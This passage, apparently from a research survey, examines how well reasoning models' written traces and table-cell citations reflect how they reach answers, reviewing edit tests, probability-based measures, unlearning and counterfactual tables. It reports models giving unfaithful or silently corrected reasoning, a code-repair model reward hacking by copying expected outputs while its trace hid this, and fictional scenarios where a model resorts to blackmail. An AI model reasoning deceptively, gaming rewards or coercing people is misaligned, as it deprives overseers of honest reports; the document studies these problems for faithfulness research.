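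They call a model's reasoning faithful if it meets two conditions. The first, stance consistency, requires each part of the output to support the same answer as the part before it or to point out a specific flaw that justifies the change. This applies to both the original output and the output after the insertion. The second, causal influence, requires the insertion to change the answer that the model's reasoning supports, its final answer, or both. They count only cases in which the inserted argument disagrees with the model's original reasoning.

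Suppose a model originally reasoned its way to 3 on the match question. The researchers then insert the argument that the team didn't concede in matches 1, 3, 4 and 6 and so won four matches without conceding. The model could respond in several ways:

| How the model continues | Final answer | Consistent? | Influenced? | Faithful by RFEval's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So the answer is four." | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
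| "But match 4 was a draw, so the answer is three." | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| "The team won matches 1, 3 and 6, so the answer is three." | 3 | No | No | No |
| "So the answer is four." | 3 | No | Yes | No |

Across 12 open reasoning models, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. Outputs on table questions were counted as faithful more often than average, at 57.9%, compared with 24.2% for writing code and 28.1% for mathematics. The rate on tables ranged from 22.6% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to 89.8% for Qwen3-32B. These percentages leave out about a quarter of the table questions, mostly because the inserted argument agreed with the model's original position.

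About two-thirds of the unfaithful table cases were inconsistent after the insertion. The inconsistency usually appeared where the model continued from the inserted argument, as in the third row above. The model gave a different answer without mentioning what was wrong with the argument it had supposedly just made.

o3 also judged which answer each part of an output supported. It usually agreed with human annotators about this (an F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken labels, of 0.95). Deciding whether a model had really identified a flaw was harder, both for o3 and for people, who agreed with each other less often about that.

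Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, may make these failures more common. Han and colleagues found that adding it after training on worked examples reduced the faithful share from 60.1% to 46.3% for Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. They suggest that the rewards depend mainly on the correct answer and format, so a model earns no extra reward when its reasoning leads to its answer.

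Outsiders can't easily run the test on the leading commercial models, because companies generally don't let users insert text into a model's reasoning. Han and colleagues tried to work around this on mathematics questions by presenting the flawed argument as an earlier message from the model and asking it to continue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.7% and GPT-5.1 scored 13.3%. However, GPT-5.1 often treated the argument as the user's and criticized it, so its low score is weak evidence of how it uses its own reasoning. Most of the evidence from edited steps therefore concerns open models.

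### When a model should reject an edit

If the table shows a 0–0 score for match 4, a model should reject an edited step that counts the match as a win. Following the false edit would make the model more faithful by some measures but less useful. The test should therefore distinguish a model that rejects the edit openly from one that rejects it silently. A trace that includes "but match 4 was a draw" explains why the answer is 3, while a trace that still counts four matches gives a false account of that answer.

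RFEval only partly makes this distinction. A model gets credit under RFEval's consistency condition for naming the flaw, but if it then returns to its original answer, it fails the causal influence condition (second row of the table above). By Han and colleagues' definitions, any output that is consistent after the insertion but shows no influence must have named a flaw, because the inserted argument always conflicts with the original reasoning. They attribute about 19% of the unfaithful table cases to missing influence. For one model, Magistral-Small, the figure is 75% of unfaithful cases across all tasks. Some of these outputs may be good explanations of how the model reached its answer.

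In other experiments, however, models often correct an error silently, giving the right answer while leaving the error in their written reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests in which errors were inserted into the reasoning for school mathematics problems. Models in the R1 family corrected the error silently in 55–78% of cases and openly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it silently in 20.1% of cases and openly in 42.7%. In the silent cases, the answer does not follow from the written steps, as when a plan gives 4 and the model answers 3.

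Some corrections fall between the two. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), one model labeled a miscalculation of "$7 less than $40" a typo and worked out the right figure. Another wrote that it would review the partial solution and correct any mistakes, then changed its approach without identifying the mistake, so a reader would know that something was wrong with the earlier steps but not which ones to discard.

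### Edits that don't sound like the model

Even a valid edit may have little effect on the answer because the new text doesn't fit what the model was writing. *Thought Branches* tested this in fictional scenarios where a model might resort to blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that, for example, expressed doubt or raised an ethical concern. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other traces had small, unstable effects. They then had the model generate many continuations from the same point and chose ones with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. A test that uses only handwritten edits can therefore underestimate how much a model depends on its reasoning.

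The model can also restore deleted content. If a researcher removes match 6 from the list and lets the model continue, the model may find the match in the table and add it again a sentence later. An answer of 3 would then follow from the final trace. *Thought Branches* deals with this by removing the content each time it reappears and counting how many attempts that takes.

Models don't seem to be very good at recognizing when their reasoning has been edited. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found only modest accuracy, and models were about as good at spotting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own. But an edit can affect a model that doesn't detect it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that a change of style alone can make it harder for a model to recover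 and reach the right answer. Some answers may therefore change because of an edit's wording rather than its content. This should be less of a problem with edits to row numbers and queries, which leave less room for style than prose.

Editing the text might also make a model seem more dependent on its steps than it is. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave models facts about invented words and asked questions that required following a chain of two to six facts, with each intermediate result written down. Editing one of these results in the text changed Qwen3-4B's final answer to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases. They then left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activity at the same step with activity recorded when the result was different. This technique, called activation patching, produced the predicted answer in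 76.9% of cases.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that scores from text edits are upper bounds, because a model may respond to a visible inconsistency in the edited text. Their control is a reason for caution about that conclusion. When they patched the original fact in the prompt, which the answer had to depend on, the answer changed as predicted in only 83% of cases, compared with 88.2% for text edits. Part of the difference between text-edit and patching scores may therefore come from the limits of patching.

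Both figures are much higher than most of the scores for Python traces or table queries. The lookup task makes the steps more useful to the model, because it needs each result to find the next fact. The researchers also tested only runs in which the model had answered correctly in the right format. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, used its steps less as the questions got harder. Patching gave the predicted answer in 68% of cases for chains of two facts but only 30% for chains of six. A model that passes an edit test on short table questions could therefore fail it on questions that take six operations.

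## Measuring dependence from the model's probabilities and gradients

An edit test usually records only whether the answer changed. Suppose a researcher deletes match 6 from a model's list, and the model's probability of answering 3 falls from 99% to 60%. The model will probably still answer 3, so the test will show no effect even though the list mattered. Researchers who can read the model's probabilities can see such shifts. If they also have its weights, they can measure how sensitive the answer is to each token.

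In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia and colleagues define three properties that a faithful trace should have. They write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer.

- Sufficiency: `H(A | C)` is low. The trace leaves little doubt about the answer.
- Completeness: `I(P; A | C) ≈ 0`. Once you have the trace, the prompt tells you almost nothing more about the answer.
- Necessity: A depends causally on C. Changing the trace changes the answer.

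`H` stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty. If a model gives the answers 3 and 4 equal probability, the entropy is 1 bit. If it is 99% sure of 3, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. `I` stands for mutual information, and `I(P; A | C)` is how much uncertainty about the answer would fall if someone who had read the trace also read the prompt. A trace that leaves out an influential hint is incomplete, because reading the hint would help predict the answer.

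The KL divergence, `D_KL(p || q) = Σ p log(p/q)`, measures how far one set of probabilities, q, is from another, p. It is zero when they match and grows as the answers likely under p become less likely under q. A gradient measures how quickly the model's probability for its answer would change if the numbers representing a token changed slightly.

### A sufficient trace that the model does not need

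Suppose a model writes "the team won matches 1, 3 and 6 without conceding" and answers 3. These made-up probabilities show what it might answer with different parts of its input:

| What the model can use | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Table, question and trace | 98% | 2% |
| Trace alone | 95% | 5% |
| Table and question alone | 97% | 3% |

The trace is sufficient, since the entropy with the trace alone is only 0.29 bits. But it isn't necessary, since removing it barely changes the probabilities. The KL divergence between the first and third rows is about 0.003 bits. If the model gave the answer 3 a probability of only 55% without the trace, the divergence would be about 0.73 bits.

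Even the 0.003 shows only that the model doesn't need its trace to answer, not that it ignored the trace. The model might count the items in the list when there is one and go back to the table only when there isn't.

### Blocking attention and comparing gradients

Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency by giving the trace to a second model, q, and calculating the entropy of its answer, `H_q(A | C)`. Using a second model avoids circularity because it tests whether the trace is informative to a model that didn't write it.

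For the other two properties, they interfere with attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it writes a new one. They block the answer's access to either the prompt or the trace and compare the resulting probabilities with the normal ones:

`KL-DE = D_KL( p(A | P, C) || p(A | C) )`

`KL-Nec = D_KL( p(A | P, C) || p(A | P) )`

DE stands for "direct effect", meaning the shortcut from prompt to answer. A faithful trace should have a low KL-DE and a high KL-Nec.

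Blocking attention to the prompt doesn't remove everything the model took from it. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of block and points out that the model computed its internal states for the trace while it could still see the prompt. Those states can carry information that the trace's text leaves out. A model could therefore score well on KL-DE even if a hint in the prompt influenced its answer through the internal states of a trace that never mentions the hint.

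The gradient measures do not alter the model's attention. Jia and colleagues calculate the size of the gradient at every token, then take the prompt's share of the total (Grad-DE, ideally low) and the trace's share (Grad-Nec, ideally high). These shares estimate the effect of a very small change, so they may miss the effect of a large one, such as deleting a row. Each share is a sum over tokens, so it may also depend on length. For example, a table with 1,000 rows could raise Grad-DE simply because it has more tokens.

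### A validation on two models

Jia and colleagues checked the measures against a hint test on GPQA questions, with four commercial models as judges. Qwen3-8B's traces acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's in 54.3%, so a sound measure should rank Qwen3-8B as more faithful.

The entropy measure and both gradient measures ranked the models correctly. KL-Nec reversed the ranking by a statistically significant margin, possibly because the hint stays in the prompt when the researchers block the trace. A model that writes "the hint says C, so I'll choose C" would probably still choose C without its trace, which makes an honest trace look unnecessary.

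Two models give only one ranking to check, and a meaningless measure would get it right half the time. The two gradient measures are also shares of the same total, so when one is high the other tends to be low, and their agreement adds little evidence. The models differ in size and training, and probably in trace length, any of which could explain a statistically significant difference on a measure. A better test would rank a dozen models, or compare one model's traces that mention the hint with those that don't. Whether a trace mentions the hint is itself a disputable standard, since Zaman and Srivastava found that traces that omit a hint can still affect the answer.

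KL-DE also has a problem when a model is nearly certain of its answer. On a model that Jia and colleagues had trained to repair code, KL-DE rose and fell with the entropy of the answer in a way that didn't seem to track the shortcut. Suppose a model is almost sure the answer is 3 when it sees the full input, and almost sure it is 4 when it can't see the prompt. If the model gives 3 a probability of one in a thousand without the prompt, KL-DE is about 10 bits. If that probability is one in a million, KL-DE is about 20 bits, although the model behaves the same way in both cases. This could easily happen in table question answering, where capable models are often nearly certain of short answers. Jia and colleagues rely mainly on the gradient measures, but KL-DE can still help researchers who don't have access to gradients.

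### Replacing one step at a time

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, score each step separately. They replace it with an irrelevant fact from a similar field, let the model write the rest of the trace again, and measure how much less likely the original answer has become:

`score = log p(answer | original trace) − log p(answer | altered trace)`

For the match question, "match 6 ended 1–0" might become "105 + 106 equals 211". A score of 0.69 means the replacement made the original answer half as likely, and a score of 3 means it became about 20 times less likely. Ye, Loffgren and colleagues use a similar measure in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, but they standardize the drop.

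One LIFT question is whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, an energetic kind of dance music, at a funeral. Qwen3-4B wrote four sensible steps and answered correctly, but every step scored zero. The question already states that raves are upbeat and funerals are sombre, so the steps only repeated it. Table questions are similar, because the table already contains the facts that the steps list.

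Unlike F_Strong, the score can't show whether the answer follows from the altered step. An irrelevant sum in the middle of a football table may simply confuse the model. Swaroop and colleagues partly allow for this in training by discarding traces that score above 8, which are typically incoherent.

They also report two variants. One keeps the later steps unchanged, which gives low scores if the last step already states the answer. The other cuts off the trace at the chosen step, so it avoids irrelevant facts.

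### Dependence on steps that give no support

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, by Liu and colleagues, measures whether a model depends on the steps that its trace presents as support. A capable language model first works out which earlier steps each step needs. Suppose a trace for the match question runs as follows:

1. The opponents failed to score in matches 1, 3, 4 and 6.
2. Match 4 was a draw.
3. Match 3 had the biggest crowd.
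4. The answer is 3.

Steps 1 and 2 support the answer, but step 3 doesn't. If the words "match 3" make the model more likely to answer 3, that dependence counts as unfaithful. Let D₁ be the dependence on steps outside the stated support and D₂ the dependence on the supporting steps, both measured by KL divergence. Unfaithfulness is `D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)`, for one step or the whole trace. Inefficiency is the share of the total dependence that goes into producing steps that never lead to the answer, like the one about the crowd.

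Liu and colleagues tested the measure by telling Qwen3-30B that an expert endorsed an answer and instructing it not to mention the endorsement. Unfaithfulness at the answer step rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on another. The score for the whole trace didn't rise.

Whole-trace unfaithfulness had no consistent link to correctness. For Qwen3-30B, wrong answers tended to have slightly more unfaithful traces than correct ones on both sets of mathematics problems, but slightly less unfaithful traces on questions that combine several facts. Inefficiency had no consistent link to correctness either. The association with uncertainty was clear only at the answer step, and it may partly result from how the measure is defined, because further steps can have little influence on an answer the model is already sure of.

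The measure keeps the question visible to the model throughout, so it compares dependence on some written steps with dependence on others. If a model took its answer straight from the table, it would depend little on any step, and the ratio wouldn't reveal this.

### Removing a step from the weights

A model may still store a fact after a researcher deletes it from the trace. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore try to remove the fact from the model itself. Zaman and Srivastava later used this unlearning method.

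The researchers take one sentence of a reasoning trace and train the model until the sentence's main words become less likely. They then ask the model the question again and have it answer without writing any reasoning. If the answer changes, they count the sentence as faithful, and they count the whole trace as faithful if it has at least one such sentence. They also check that the model still gives the same answers to unrelated questions.

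Across four small models and five sets of multiple-choice questions, the share of faithful traces ranged from 22.2% to 85.7%. Tutek and colleagues also asked people to rate how well individual steps supported the model's answer. These ratings correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of unlearning each step, further evidence that plausibility is a poor guide to faithfulness.

Some of the effect comes from the unlearning itself. Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, repeated the test on Llama-3 8B. Unlearning a real step changed the answer in 36.3% of cases, compared with 22.1% for an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The difference of about 14 points is a better estimate of what the step's content contributed. This difference was much smaller for a 70-billion-parameter model.

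The test also differs from the others in measuring the answer the model gives without its trace. It applies only when that answer is the same as the one given with the trace. A positive result suggests that the trace mentions knowledge the model uses, but not that writing the step helped to produce the answer. For a table question, unlearning "match 6 ended 1–0" would probably have little effect on the answer, since the model could still read the score in the table.

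### Training models on these measures

Training can change what traces reveal, but higher scores are not always good evidence of faithfulness. In CoT Gradient, Jia and colleagues' most consistent method, only the trace's tokens directly shape the model's weights during reinforcement learning. They tested it on a code-repair task that rewarded models for passing visible tests, and the models learned to cheat by copying the expected outputs into their programs. Their reasoning almost never showed this after ordinary training but often did after CoT Gradient, although the models kept cheating.

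CoT Gradient also made models mention hints more often in arithmetic problems. But Jia and colleagues counted a mention whenever the trace contained the hinted number, which a trace arguing for the hinted answer would usually contain anyway. In a more convincing test, they changed the hint in either the prompt or the trace. Ordinary training made the answer increasingly sensitive to the prompt, and CoT Gradient largely prevented this.

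In CASE, Wang and colleagues combine training with a block that keeps the model from attending to the question while it answers. They replaced traces with dots to see whether the answers changed. On one set of science questions, the share of answers that changed was 4% with neither method, 8% with training alone, 61% with the block alone and 64% with both. Much of this increase is almost inevitable with the block, because a model without the question or the trace has little left to use but the answer options. Blind guessing among four options would change the answer about 75% of the time.

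LIFT raised its own score in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by between 48% and 1,722%, and both variants of the score rose too. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, although Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 50% to 41%. When they trained Qwen3-8B for faithfulness alone, it had a score of 3.1 and an accuracy of 39% on those problems, compared with a score of 1.3 and an accuracy of 87% when they also rewarded correct answers.

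The funeral question shows that these gains are ambiguous. After training, Qwen3-4B's steps each scored about 3, so an irrelevant fact made the correct answer about 20 times less likely, even though the question still contained everything the model needed. The model depended more on its trace, but this also made it easier to disrupt. Swaroop and colleagues themselves warn that a model trained this way could appear more faithful than it is.

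After training on Liu and colleagues' measure, unfaithfulness on mathematics problems was 19.66%, almost the same as after ordinary fine-tuning (19.77%) and higher than before any fine-tuning (17.26%).

To check whether improvements were real, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on one measure and tested them on others in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. In 47 of 55 cases, training on the unlearning measure improved scores on tests that alter the text or compare its use of the input. Training on one text-editing test improved the score on another in only 96 of 144 cases. A gain on a single measure may therefore be specific to that measure.

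These experiments covered science, logic, mathematics, general knowledge and code, but not tables, and mostly used open models of up to 14 billion parameters. The gradient and unlearning measures also require a model's weights, so outsiders can't apply them to the leading commercial models that many people use to read tables.

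## Testing whether the answer depends on the cited cells

Some systems cite table cells as evidence for an answer or for each step of their reasoning. These citations are easier to check than a paragraph of prose because a reader only has to look at the cells. This check can show whether the cells support the claim, but not whether the model used them to reach its answer.

Suppose a system answers that a team won three matches without conceding, and cites the goals for and against in matches 1, 3 and 6. Those cells contain 2–0, 3–0 and 1–0, so they support the answer. To test whether the answer depends on them, a researcher changes match 6 to 1–1 and asks the question again. The answer should fall from 3 to 2. If it stays at 3, the system probably didn't rely on that score. The researcher also restores the original table and changes only an attendance figure, which should leave the answer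 at 3. Without this control, a system that changes its answer after every edit could appear to depend on the cited cells.

A citation is grounded if the cited cells support the answer, and faithful if the model used them to produce it. A citation can have either property without the other. A model that reproduces an answer from its training data may still cite the right cells, so its citation is grounded but not faithful. A model that counts the zeros under "goals against" and answers 4 may cite those four zeros. That citation is faithful but not grounded, because the model used the zeros even though they don't support the answer.

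A language model that gives an answer generates the citation as text too, but when a program computes the answer, the system can take the citation from the program, as Plan-of-SQLs does when it highlights the cells involved in each query.

### Comparing citations with human labels

The most direct way to score support is to have people mark the cells that support each answer. Precision is the share of cited cells that people marked, and recall is the share of marked cells that the system cited. Suppose people mark both goals cells in each of matches 1, 3 and 6, for a total of six, and a system cites the goals against in matches 1, 3, 4 and 6. Three of the four cited cells were marked, so precision is 75%, and three of the six marked cells were cited, so recall is 50%.

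Good labels are scarce. In *TRACEBACK*, Anvekar, Park and colleagues (2026) inspected 500 examples each from FeTaQA and ToTTo, a dataset of one-sentence descriptions of Wikipedia tables. They found errors in 55.3% of the FeTaQA labels and 21.7% of the ToTTo labels. For a FeTaQA question about which films Pooja Ramachandran played Cathy in, the labels include *Pizza*, in which she played someone else.

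CITEBench is a set of about 1,500 examples in which people linked each phrase of an answer to its table cells. The examples come from FeTaQA, ToTTo and AITQA, which has questions about airlines' annual reports. The labels also cover cells that an answer depends on but doesn't mention. For example, one question is which energy source is the most efficient among those that are cheap and scalable enough. The answer mentions only wind power and its efficiency, but finding it also requires the cost and scalability columns.

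TraceBack, the system that Anvekar and colleagues tested on CITEBench, receives a table, a question and a finished answer. A language model picks the relevant columns, writes conditions to filter the rows and splits the question into smaller ones. It then finds the cells that answer each small question and links them to phrases in the answer. With GPT-4o as the language model, TraceBack cited cells much more precisely than the four other methods in the comparison:

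| Dataset | TraceBack's precision | TraceBack's recall | Best precision of the others | Best recall of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo | 74.20% | 67.05% | 42.70% | 53.80% |
| FeTaQA | 89.81% | 78.84% | 56.50% | 46.16% |
| AITQA | 52.37% | 95.22% | 31.96% | 97.10% |

On the airline reports, nearly half of the cells that TraceBack cited were unnecessary. The step that trims the table seems to be responsible, since removing it raised precision on these reports to 86.33%. However, trimming helped on the other two datasets.

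These scores are good evidence that TraceBack finds cells that support an answer, but they are no evidence that those cells were used to produce it, because TraceBack starts after the answer exists. TraceBack would look for the same cells whether somebody guessed that the team won three matches without conceding or a database counted those matches.

One of the other methods adapts a toolkit called Inseq to estimate, from a model's gradients and attention, which cells influenced the output. This comes closer to measuring which cells the model used. But CITEBench compares the method's citations with the cells that people consider good evidence, so if a model had relied on the attendance column, correctly citing that column would count as an error.

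### Scoring support without labels

Marking cells by hand is slow, so Anvekar and colleagues also propose FAIRScore, which doesn't need labels. A language model turns each cited cell into a short statement that includes its column heading, and splits the answer into short statements too. It then decides which statements from the cells support which statements from the answer:

`Recall = a / (a + b)`

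`Precision = c / (c + d)`

Here *a* is the number of answer statements that at least one cell statement supports, and *b* is the number that none supports. *c* is the number of cell statements that match something in the answer, and *d* is the number that match nothing in it.

Suppose the answer is "Match 3 drew 5,200 people and match 6 drew 3,300", and the system cites match 3's attendance, goals for and goals against. The citation supports one of the answer's two statements, so recall is 50%. Only one of the three cited cells matches the answer, so precision is 33%.

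FAIRScore often disagrees with human labels. For the cells that people had marked, which should score close to 100%, it gave a precision of 83.20% and a recall of 88.34%. For TraceBack's citations on the airline reports, it gave a recall of 57.27%, compared with 95.65% by the human labels. Anvekar and colleagues attribute this gap to the varied language and structure of financial tables. Answers that need a calculation may add to the problem, since no single cell shows that the team won three matches without conceding.

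Like the human labels, FAIRScore gives TraceBack higher precision than the four other methods on every dataset, but it doesn't rank those four in the same order. On ToTTo, prompting a model with a few examples has the highest precision of the four by FAIRScore and the lowest by the human labels. The same happens on the airline reports. FAIRScore can therefore detect a large difference in support, but it is too poor a guide to smaller ones to justify the researchers' claim that it still ranks methods correctly.

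### Training a model to cite

In RSAT, a method by Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, a model cites cells for each step. RSAT's "faithfulness" score measures grounding. It is the average probability, estimated by the language model DeBERTa, that the cited values entail each step's sentence. A step with no citations scores zero. DeBERTa is given only the cells' values, apparently without their column headings, so the evidence that the team won match 6 without conceding might be just "1 0".

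The researchers trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in two stages. The models first learned the format from examples written by Claude Opus 4.5. A program checked the form of these examples, but not whether the cited cells supported the steps. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, valid citations, few citations, and a high DeBERTa score. The average score was 0.224 after the first stage and 0.826 after the second. In one example about a concert tour, a model cited 15 cells for a single step after the first stage and one date per step after the second.

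The rise from 0.224 to 0.826 is hard to interpret because the reward and the test score both came from DeBERTa. The models may have learned to write sentences that get high scores from DeBERTa, whether or not people would agree that the cells support them. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge this problem and say a study with human judges is needed.

The paper offers two partial defences against the objection that the models merely learned to produce output that DeBERTa scores highly. First, when the DeBERTa reward was removed, the score fell from 0.977 to 0.117 for Qwen 7B and from 0.972 to 0.031 for Llama 8B, but the same drop would be expected if the objection were correct. Second, the full training improved the models' answers, but Qwen 7B's answers also improved without the DeBERTa reward. Its answer score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, was 0.576 after the first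 stage, 0.619 after the full training and 0.635 without the DeBERTa reward.

In the same experiment, the citations became what the researchers called "essentially *random*" without the reward, while the answers were about as good as before. These models evidently didn't need well-chosen citations to answer well, so good citations from the fully trained models are weak evidence of how those models reach their answers.

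### Citations that small models add afterwards

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy also had untrained versions of the models answer first and find the cells in a second pass. They report that only 12.7% of the outputs were usable, although their figures for the six models average 11.9%. They conclude that a model has to cite cells while it reasons.

The experiment doesn't establish that, because most of the failures were in formatting. Depending on the model, between 76% and nearly 100% of second-pass outputs were empty or not in JSON, the structured text format that the prompt required. Untrained models that cited cells as they answered also produced usable output only 38% of the time on average. When Qwen 7B's second pass was usable, its citations seem to have been no worse. If unusable outputs count as zero, the usable ones averaged about 0.19 on DeBERTa's score, compared with 0.15 when the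 same untrained model cited as it answered. TraceBack's results also show that a larger model can find supporting cells after an answer has been given.

Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *VITAB-A*, tested whether models can find the cells when the table is a picture. They used 200 tables and showed each one as an image, as a text table in a format called Markdown, and as JSON. In one task the models answered questions. In another they received the correct answer and had to name the cells that supported it. The averages for four open models with about 4 billion parameters, across three styles of prompt, were:

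| Table format | Correct answers | Correct cells | Correct rows | Correct columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 48.7% | 33.9% | 61.0% | 44.2% |
| Markdown | 55.1% | 25.6% | 71.6% | 30.0% |
| JSON | 55.2% | 0.9% | 5.9% | 26.2% |

The models were worse at citing than at answering in every format, but they cited best when the table was shown as an image. Alqurnawi and colleagues suggest that the layout of an image helps a model keep track of rows and columns. With JSON, the models answered more than half the questions correctly but cited the right row only 6% of the time. They may have found the right data but failed to work out its coordinates.

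A wrong citation therefore doesn't show that a model ignored the right cell, but a user who relies on the citation will still look in the wrong place. Alqurnawi and colleagues tested two measures of the model's confidence, the probabilities it assigned to the cells and its own rating of its certainty, and found that neither reliably indicated whether its citations were accurate.

### Citations that match words

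Research on text documents has gone further in separating whether a source supports an answer from whether the model used it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that retrieve documents and cite them in their answers. It calls a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from what it learned in training and then look for a document that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The resulting citation can look identical to a citation of a document the model relied on.

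They propose two tests. If a researcher alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or find its support elsewhere. If a researcher adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too.

Wallat and colleagues ran only the test with irrelevant material. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. They took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the researchers had picked that document at random, 57% if the model had identified it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

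This is good evidence that the model sometimes cites a document because it contains the right words. It is weaker evidence of how often ordinary citations are unfaithful, because the abstract's figure of up to 57% unfaithful citations comes from documents that the researchers had altered to attract a citation. Wallat and colleagues also point out that adding text could change how the model produces its answer.

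The test would be easy to apply to tables. Suppose the question is how many people attended match 3, and the answer is 5,200. A researcher could add a column for programmes sold and enter 5,200 for match 2. If the system now cites that cell, it is probably searching the table for the number in its answer.

### Earlier tests on tables

Long before current language models, researchers were changing tables and questions to find out what models used. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) examined Neural Programmer, a system that chose a series of operations and columns for each question. They measured each word's effect on these choices by adding up the gradients as they moved gradually from an empty question to the full one. The choices often depended more on words like "at" and "the" than on nouns and adjectives.

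Adding an empty phrase such as "in not a lot of words" to a question could change Neural Programmer's answer. The model normally answered 33.5% of WikiTableQuestions questions correctly, but it answered only 3.3% of them correctly no matter which of the researchers' phrases was added. On altered versions of the tables, its accuracy was 23%.

A cited cell can support an answer even if the system didn't use that cell to produce it. When asked which nation won the most gold medals, Neural Programmer chose the first row of the table, which was correct because the table listed the nations in order of gold medals. Citing that nation's medal count would have supported the answer, although the system had relied on the row's position. If a researcher changed the table so that the second nation had the most gold medals, without moving its row, a system that picks the first row would still give the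 same answer.

In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (2021), Gupta, Bhat and colleagues ran a similar test on statements about Wikipedia infoboxes, the summary tables beside many articles. A model had to decide whether a table entailed a statement, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers had people mark the rows needed for each decision, then deleted those rows. A model that relied on them should then have answered "neither", but about 76% of the "entail" verdicts and 79% of the "contradict" verdicts did not change to that answer.

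Gupta and colleagues found that some of RoBERTa's verdicts came from the wording of the statements. A version of the model that never saw the tables got 60% right on the standard test set, compared with 75% for the full model. When people edited the tables so that the correct verdict flipped between "entail" and "contradict", the full model's accuracy on such statements fell from 72% to 44%. RoBERTa is much weaker than today's models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the method still works.

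*FREB-TQA* (Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues, 2024) ran the test closest to the one with the match table. For each of about 2,000 questions, annotators changed one or two cells so that the correct answer changed, and separately made an edit that didn't change it. In one example, the question is who received the fewest votes, and the answer is Olsson, with 4. Raising Olsson's total to 361 makes Leslie the answer. Raising Leslie's total from 15 to 1,500 instead leaves Olsson as the answer.

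None of the systems tested did consistently well across the benchmark, which also includes reordered tables and tables with the relevant cells removed. However, the annotators first cut each table down to the part that mattered for the question, so the paired changes test whether a system can calculate with the right cells, not whether it can find them in a full table. Because the systems didn't choose the cells, the results also can't show whether the systems' citations are trustworthy.

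### Tables that contradict known facts

The match table describes an unnamed team, so no model can know its results in advance. But many benchmark tables contain public facts that a model may have learned in training. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) tested whether models rely on such knowledge, using ContraTable, a benchmark built from a real football database. They made a second version of the database with the same structure but different facts, including countries' capitals, clubs' home countries and players' citizenship and height. They wrote 214 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair for each version, and did not tell the models which version they were seeing. The correct answer is always the one that follows from the tables in the prompt.

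The questions have three levels of difficulty. Level 1 takes one row of one table, level 2 requires following links between tables, and level 3 also involves work such as ordering transfers by date or comparing values. GPT-5.4-Mini, a small OpenAI model, scored as follows:

| Level | Original tables | Altered tables | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (61 pairs) | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0 points |
| 2 (79 pairs) | 94.94% | 84.81% | 10.13 points |
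| 3 (74 pairs) | 77.03% | 58.11% | 18.92 points |

Wang and Liu interpret the gap as a sign that models fall back on memory when a question gets harder. Suppose the altered tables place Real Madrid in Norway and give Norway's capital as Lima. Asked for the capital of the club's country, a model can look up both facts and answer "Lima", or it can answer "Madrid" from memory. On the original tables, both methods give "Madrid", so recall would raise accuracy there and lower it on the altered tables. Wang and Liu also found that many explanations for changed answers used real-world facts instead of the values in the tables.

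Recall is therefore a plausible cause, but there are others. Unfamiliar combinations of facts might lead a model to wrong answers other than the real-world one. The two questions in a pair share a template, but Wang and Liu filled in the details separately from each database, so one question may be harder than the other. They also used GPT-4o to mark the answers and explanations, and checked its judgements by hand. But GPT-4o has also learned the real facts, so it may have made more mistakes when marking answers based on altered ones.

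GPT-5.4-Mini is also the only one of the ten models whose gap grew at both steps. For six of the others, the gap was largest at level 2. Wang and Liu note that weaker models got so few level 3 questions right on the original tables that they had little accuracy to lose. That doesn't explain the result for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which got 94.59% of them right and still had a slightly smaller gap at level 3 (5.4 points) than at level 2 (6.3 points). The samples are small, too. GPT-5.4-Mini's gaps correspond to 8 questions at level 2 and 14 at level 3, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

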